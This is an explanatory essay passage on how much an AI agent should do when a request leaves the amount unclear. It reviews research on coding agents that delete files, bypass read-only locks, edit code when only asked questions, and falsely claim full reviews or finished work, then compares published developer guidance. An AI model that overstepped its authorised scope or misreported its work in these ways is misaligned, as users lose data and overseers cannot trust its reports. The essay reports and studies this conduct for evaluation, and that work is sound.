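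*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, handled harmless requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the login details for a live database. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

The main test covered six models, 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent fell into fewer traps than a scripted reckless one, to make sure it could distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

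A separate set of 76 scenarios tested what happens when the user states the limits of the job. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had authorised. The table shows how often Claude Code took an unrequested action.

| Model running in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
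| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that agents given such a text match their actions to its wording instead of inferring the limits from the situation. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because an agent that was good at inferring limits would also make fewer mistakes once told what they were. The right-hand column is more worrying, because it shows that the agent overstepped the limits in roughly one run in six when it had to infer them, or one in five with MiniMax-M2.7.

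The effect also shrank in the main test, where the wording of the requests and the contents of the folders varied as well. For GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked and probably unusually sensitive to stated limits, so 17.1 points is closer to an upper bound than to a typical effect.

In the main test, the software around the model seemed to matter more than the model itself, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers contradicts this. In the main test, Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues.

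The follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran the same four agents with five models, 500 times for each pairing. Unrequested actions occurred in 19.51 per cent of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8 per cent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 per cent for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands was now the worst of the four agents, and its rate with Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8 per cent.

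The methods differed in ways that could explain much of the change. *SNARE* did extra runs of the kinds of scenario that had already provoked unrequested actions, and added text or files that nudged the agent towards overstepping. It also counted any unexpected new or missing file, even if the user would have been happy with it. *SNARE* therefore describes 19.51 per cent as a measure of how often its method can provoke the behaviour, not of how often ordinary users would encounter it. Both studies suggest that the surrounding software matters a lot, but they don't reliably rank the four agents.

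A test under realistic conditions found milder overreach. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway through. A language model then played the user and steered the conversation towards one of three situations, while the model under test played the agent. The 100 sessions, three situations and three tested models made 900 audits. Another model scored how far the agent exceeded its instructions, from 1 (least) to 10. The averages were 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.53 for Kimi K3, and about seven in ten audits scored 1.

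The averages combine situations with very different results. In one situation, users only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits changed only comments or documents. A human reviewer who didn't count such edits agreed with the automated judge in seven of ten sampled cases, so the figures for edits that changed how a program works would be lower.

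When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and reported that it was feasible. That request is close to a question about an amount. If the bakery owner asked, "Could we ever do 200 a week?", a similar agent might sign up for a delivery platform to find out.

In another situation, the agent needed to edit a file marked read-only. The three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 cases out of 100. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 cases. Written limits also helped in the paired scenarios, so it's worth giving the bakery's agent one, such as "don't sign contracts". But a written limit may not be enough if a breach would be very expensive.

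### What mistakes cost real users

These tests mostly measure how often something goes wrong, whereas *o* depends on how much harm it does. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both how often failures happen and how much harm they do, using 20,574 real coding sessions. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to what the agent had done or corrected it. The agent had gone beyond the request in 10.2 per cent of these episodes and had misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent, typically by claiming success too early.

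Most of the mistakes did little harm. In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the user lost only effort or trust, and in another 8.4 per cent the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, the damage was hard to reverse. Five of those 11 affected something outside the project.

Rare damage can still account for most of the total cost. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 5 euros of the user's time and a hard-to-reverse one costs 20,000 euros. The 11 hard-to-reverse episodes would then cost 220,000 euros, and all the others about 80,000. The 20,000 figure is invented, but severe cases do happen. *Overeager Coding Agents* cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026. The bakery's agent should therefore include a small chance of a large loss in *o*, especially before it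 acts on anything outside the shop.

The mild consequences of most episodes also depended on somebody watching. Among the episodes with a visible fix, 91.5 per cent needed the user to object first, and the agent corrected itself in only 3 per cent. An owner who is baking all morning can't supervise an agent that closely. The data also omit mistakes that users never noticed, probably including many shortfalls, since missing work is easier to overlook than a deleted file.

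### Agents that stop short

An agent can fall short even when the user states the amount. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of different items in software projects, such as files that matched a description. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items. At 100 items, they completed only three of nine tasks in each version of the test, and adding a checklist to the instructions didn't help.

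Part of the problem was keeping count. A simpler agent built on GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 31 per cent across targets from 10 to 100 items. Software that stopped the agent from finishing early raised this to 47 per cent. When the software also tracked the agent's submissions and filtered out repeats, success reached 69 per cent. So even if the bakery owner says "80", her agent could count some customers twice and stop after reaching only 65. It should take the count from the shop's order system instead of keeping a tally in the conversation.

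The bakery could use this software with one change, which is to let the agent ask the user when it doesn't know the target number. Cai and colleagues counted a question to the user as a form of stopping early, and their software blocked it until the agent had reached the target. That is reasonable only when the user has stated the number.

Shortfalls do more harm when the agent hides them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to check the security of a billing service. All the files would have fit in each model's working memory. The test was lenient, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

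In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It admitted this in 19.6 per cent of those incomplete runs, falsely claimed a full review in 52.8 per cent, and didn't mention the unread files in the rest. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent didn't admit leaving files unread ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files after smaller ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

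They had also planted one to four faults in each collection, so they could measure what the user would have lost:

| What the agent read and reported | Planted faults it missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and said so | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most faults, partly because admissions were more common in a task whose faults were hard to find. But their users would have known to look further, whereas a user who was falsely told that the review was complete might have released the software. An honest report can therefore make a large shortfall less harmful than a small hidden one.

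Agents also often stop when they could continue. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients, 71 per cent of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions, so a higher limit would not have helped most of the others. Of the 717 final summaries in which the agent clearly claimed the case was complete, 32 per cent were wrong.

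*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found similar "false finishes" in long computing tasks, where agents did much of the work and then stopped with plenty of time left. The agents couldn't see the check that decided whether a task was complete, just as the bakery's agent can't see the owner's level. The comparison is loose, because the check tested whether the work met its requirements, not how much of something a person wanted.

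Agents may also deliver a minimal version of the job. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to add a drop-down list of internet domains to a web page. It changed one component and reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. In that study, 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success were claims that unfinished work was complete.

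Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may reward reports that look complete because the people or programs that grade the work can't always check it. But the small models in the earlier budget experiment kept searching long after the results had become useless, so agents don't have a general tendency to stop too soon.

An agent can do too little of what the user asked for and also do things the user never asked for, so the results of the two groups of tests don't offset each other. It might write to 50 of the bakery's 100 former customers, say it had written to them all, and redesign the menu without being asked. Telling it to be more ambitious could lead to more unrequested work, while an instruction to be more cautious could leave even more letters unwritten. The owner would do better to check how many letters went out and separately limit what the agent may change.

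### A shop with no profit target

A trial with a real shop shows that a wrong target doesn't explain every bad result. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published excerpt of the instructions doesn't specify an amount of profit or ask for the maximum.

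The instructions were more specific about other quantities. According to the passage Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the machine holds about 30 of each product, and the model should not place orders "excessively larger than this". The model therefore had a minimum balance and a rough limit on stock, but no aspiration level for profit.

In a follow-up report that December, Anthropic wrote that the shop lost money over time, and that employees had goaded the model into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A shop that loses money falls short of any profit its owner could want, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model would have guessed the right amount. Telling it the amount would probably not have prevented the losses. The model was also much weaker than current ones.

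The bakery's agent could make the same kind of mistake by winning orders with discounts that are too deep, as the cupcake offer did. Before it spends much effort estimating her level, it should check that each extra order leaves her better off.

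## What AI developers' published guidance tells models to do

AI developers have had to decide how a model should treat an incomplete request, and two of them publish long documents that address this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Anthropic's Claude models to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI (2025) has a similar document, the Model Spec.

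Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI admitted the same about its models in October 2025 and again when it revised the Spec a year later, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In the tests of unrequested actions described earlier, models from both companies overstepped.

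### Neither too literal nor too liberal

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and both of its examples are partly about amounts. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so one word could be too few. Someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so rewriting the content would be too much. For the bakery, stopping at 41 orders would be too literal a reading of "more", and renting a second kitchen to reach 200 would probably be too liberal. The examples don't help an agent choose between 50 and 80 orders.

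The two examples concern what Anthropic calls *immediate desires*, the specific outcomes someone wants from this interaction. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider *final goals*, the deeper reasons for the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, if the bakery's agent notices that the delivery charge doesn't cover the cost of delivery, it should tell the owner but not change the charge.

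*Background desiderata* are unstated standards that the work should meet, such as not switching to a different programming language. Anthropic points out that a user might not mention these even when asked about their final goals, so an agent that relies on questions may miss them. Asking the owner "How many orders would be enough?" is unlikely to reveal that she refuses to bake on Sundays, although this may determine the most orders she wants. The agent could learn more from the shop's opening hours.

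Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. But the most plausible amount isn't always the best target. In the earlier calculation, 50 orders was the most probable level, but 80 was the better target if a missing order was four times as bad as an unwanted one. Anthropic also tells Claude to balance the user's different needs, which leaves room for such a calculation. However, it generally prefers the model's judgement to fixed procedures.

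Anthropic also tells Claude that being unhelpful is never trivially safe, because failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes worth it. If an owner wants 80 orders a week and the agent stops at 50 to be safe, the owner loses 30 orders a week.

### The London trip

OpenAI relies more on explicit limits. In September 2025 it added a rule that an agent must act within a *scope of autonomy*, meaning the agreed limits on what it may do, spend and affect without asking again. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare this to the scope of work a consultant agrees with a client. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects the user will accept and when the agent must pause. It also needs an end time, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

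In OpenAI's main example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The user tells it to book everything through a saved travel account but doesn't mention a budget. Before booking, the assistant proposes a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections.

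Once the user agrees to a spending limit, the assistant must keep to it. Suppose it then finds a trip for $4,150, which is over the limit, with a hotel beside the meetings, while the best hotel within the limit is forty minutes away. It must not book the better trip, even if it is sure the user would be delighted. It should describe the trip and ask for approval. OpenAI allows no exceptions for actions that seem to be in the user's interest.

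OpenAI's rule is stricter than the value-of-information rule. Suppose the bakery's agent finds an advert that is outside its scope and is 95 per cent sure that the owner would approve it. The advert is worth 100 euros to her if she wants it and costs her 50 if she doesn't. Buying it without asking has an expected value of 92.50 euros. Asking first has an expected value of 90 euros, because it avoids the possible loss but takes 5 euros' worth of her time. The agent should therefore buy the advert under the value-of-information rule, but under OpenAI's rule it must ask.

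The strict rule costs her 2.50 euros here, which seems fair because the 95 per cent is only the agent's estimate. If the true figure were 85 per cent, asking would be better by the same 2.50 euros. Even Anthropic accepts that clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe or when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough.

A scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. A baker who has just approved fifteen small requests might approve a year-long delivery contract out of habit.

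The $4,000 was also the assistant's figure, so the user's agreement shows only that they didn't object, not that they wanted to spend that much. The same is true of an owner who accepts a suggestion of 80 orders. OpenAI separately tells its models to keep each action proportionate to the objective, so the assistant shouldn't spend the full $4,000 if a suitable trip costs $3,000.

### The average, reasonable person

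OpenAI tells its models that when a request is ambiguous, they should generally assume the user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid asking trivial questions. This assumption is in effect a prior, and it works well for the London trip because most travellers prefer non-stop flights.

OpenAI's assumption is harder to apply to the bakery, since the average person has no opinion about how many online orders a bakery should have. The agent would have to consider the average owner of a similar business instead. The UK survey gives a rough idea of what such owners want, though any group average is a poor guide to what an ambitious owner wants. But OpenAI treats the assumption as a weak default that the user's instructions override, including implicit ones, so if the owner has mentioned opening a second shop, the agent should take that into account.

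If the user's intent is still unclear, the assistant should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent that acts in the world should also try to minimise the expected *irreversible* harm from a misunderstanding. For the bakery, this usually favours starting with 50 orders, unless a shortfall would be just as permanent, as it would be before Christmas.

### The October 2026 revision

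OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It now has five main values, and OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It still includes the London trip, with the same $4,000 and 24 hours, and still bans exceeding the scope for the user's own good, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

The revision adds guidance on using what a model already knows about someone, which matters for an agent that relies on clues. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model helps a user compare job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. The bakery's agent could likewise write, "You said last year's rise of 25 per cent was plenty, so I'm aiming for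 about 50 orders. Has that changed?"

Another example concerns how far an old instruction extends. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask. By the same reasoning, a remark the owner made about ordinary weekly orders may not apply to Christmas hampers.

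According to Clubic, OpenAI also doesn't want a model to confuse its prediction of what someone wants with a decision they have made. So a posterior probability of 0.775 that the owner wants 50 orders may justify working towards 50, but the agent shouldn't record that she chose it.

OpenAI has loosened its guidance on controlling side effects, moving it from the "root" level, which no user can override, to a default that users can explicitly override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change and also complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The second criticism seems fair when the question is how much of something a user wants, since a request for "more online orders" has no clear end point like the London trip, which is finished when everything is booked.

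### Do what I mean and check

In 2024 the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed a simpler approach called "do what I mean and check". The AI's central goal would be to follow a person's instructions as they meant them, and it would check its understanding with them before doing anything important. Herd was writing about future systems with general intelligence. He liked the idea partly because nobody would have to write down human values precisely in advance.

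In 2025 he wrote that developers now seemed more likely to rely on instruction-following, but that making it work looked harder than he had thought. He worried, among other things, that companies train models for several aims at once. A model that has also learned to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems might put one of those aims ahead of its instructions at a critical moment. A much milder version of this problem is that an agent trained strongly to complete tasks might skip the check because it delays the work.

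| | Default when the amount is unclear | When to ask | Error it guards against more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | The most plausible reading | When the request is genuinely ambiguous | Both, with an explicit warning about too much caution |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A safe guess, based on a reasonable person's goals | When agreeing the scope, and before going outside it | Overshoot |
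| Herd's proposal | The agent's best guess at what the person meant | Before acting on that guess, if the action is important | Misunderstanding in either direction |

At the bakery, an agent that followed Anthropic's guidance would fix the order page without asking first, since that helps at every level. It would then ask the owner about adverts only if it considered the choice between 50 and 80 a genuine ambiguity. It probably should consider it one, because the difference would cost her about 300 euros.

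Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent would first propose limits, such as 300 euros, an end date and no contracts, and then work within them. It would have to tell her if a broader scope would substantially improve the results, which gives some protection against undershoot. But it can recognise a substantial improvement only if it has some idea of how many orders she wants.

An agent following Herd's proposal might write, "I take it you'd like about 80 orders a week, which would need around 300 euros of adverts. Is that right?" The check is useful only because it includes the amount. If the agent asked, "You want more online orders, correct?", the owner would say yes and the agent would learn nothing.

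### Limits without a target

A limit on spending or time reduces overshoot, but the agent can't tell from it how much of the goal to achieve. With a budget of 300 euros, an end date and a ban on contracts, the bakery's agent could stop at 41, 50 or 80 orders without breaking any of these limits.

OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a short record, with fields for the tools the agent may use, any constraints on those tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. The example record has no field for how much the user wants, so this would have to go in the free-text field for additional details. It belongs in the record because OpenAI also says a good scope should settle the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals.

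A spending limit doesn't always prevent too many orders, either. A cap on advertising spending would not have limited the damage in the cupcake case, so an agent allowed to offer discounts also needs a cap on the number of discounted orders.

If the agent has to agree a scope with the owner anyway, it can ask about the amount very cheaply. Suppose one more line takes her a minute to read and answer. At 30 euros an hour, that costs 50 cents, whereas a reliable answer was worth 7.7 euros even in the less favourable of the two earlier cases. The whole proposal could fit in one message:

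> I'll start with the order page and a letter to past customers, which should get you to about 50 orders a week. I'm guessing you'd like around 80, but I'll check with you before buying adverts. I won't spend more than 300 euros, offer discounts or sign any contracts, and I'll stop on 30 November unless you extend the deadline. Is 80 about right, and is there a number that would be too many for the kitchen?
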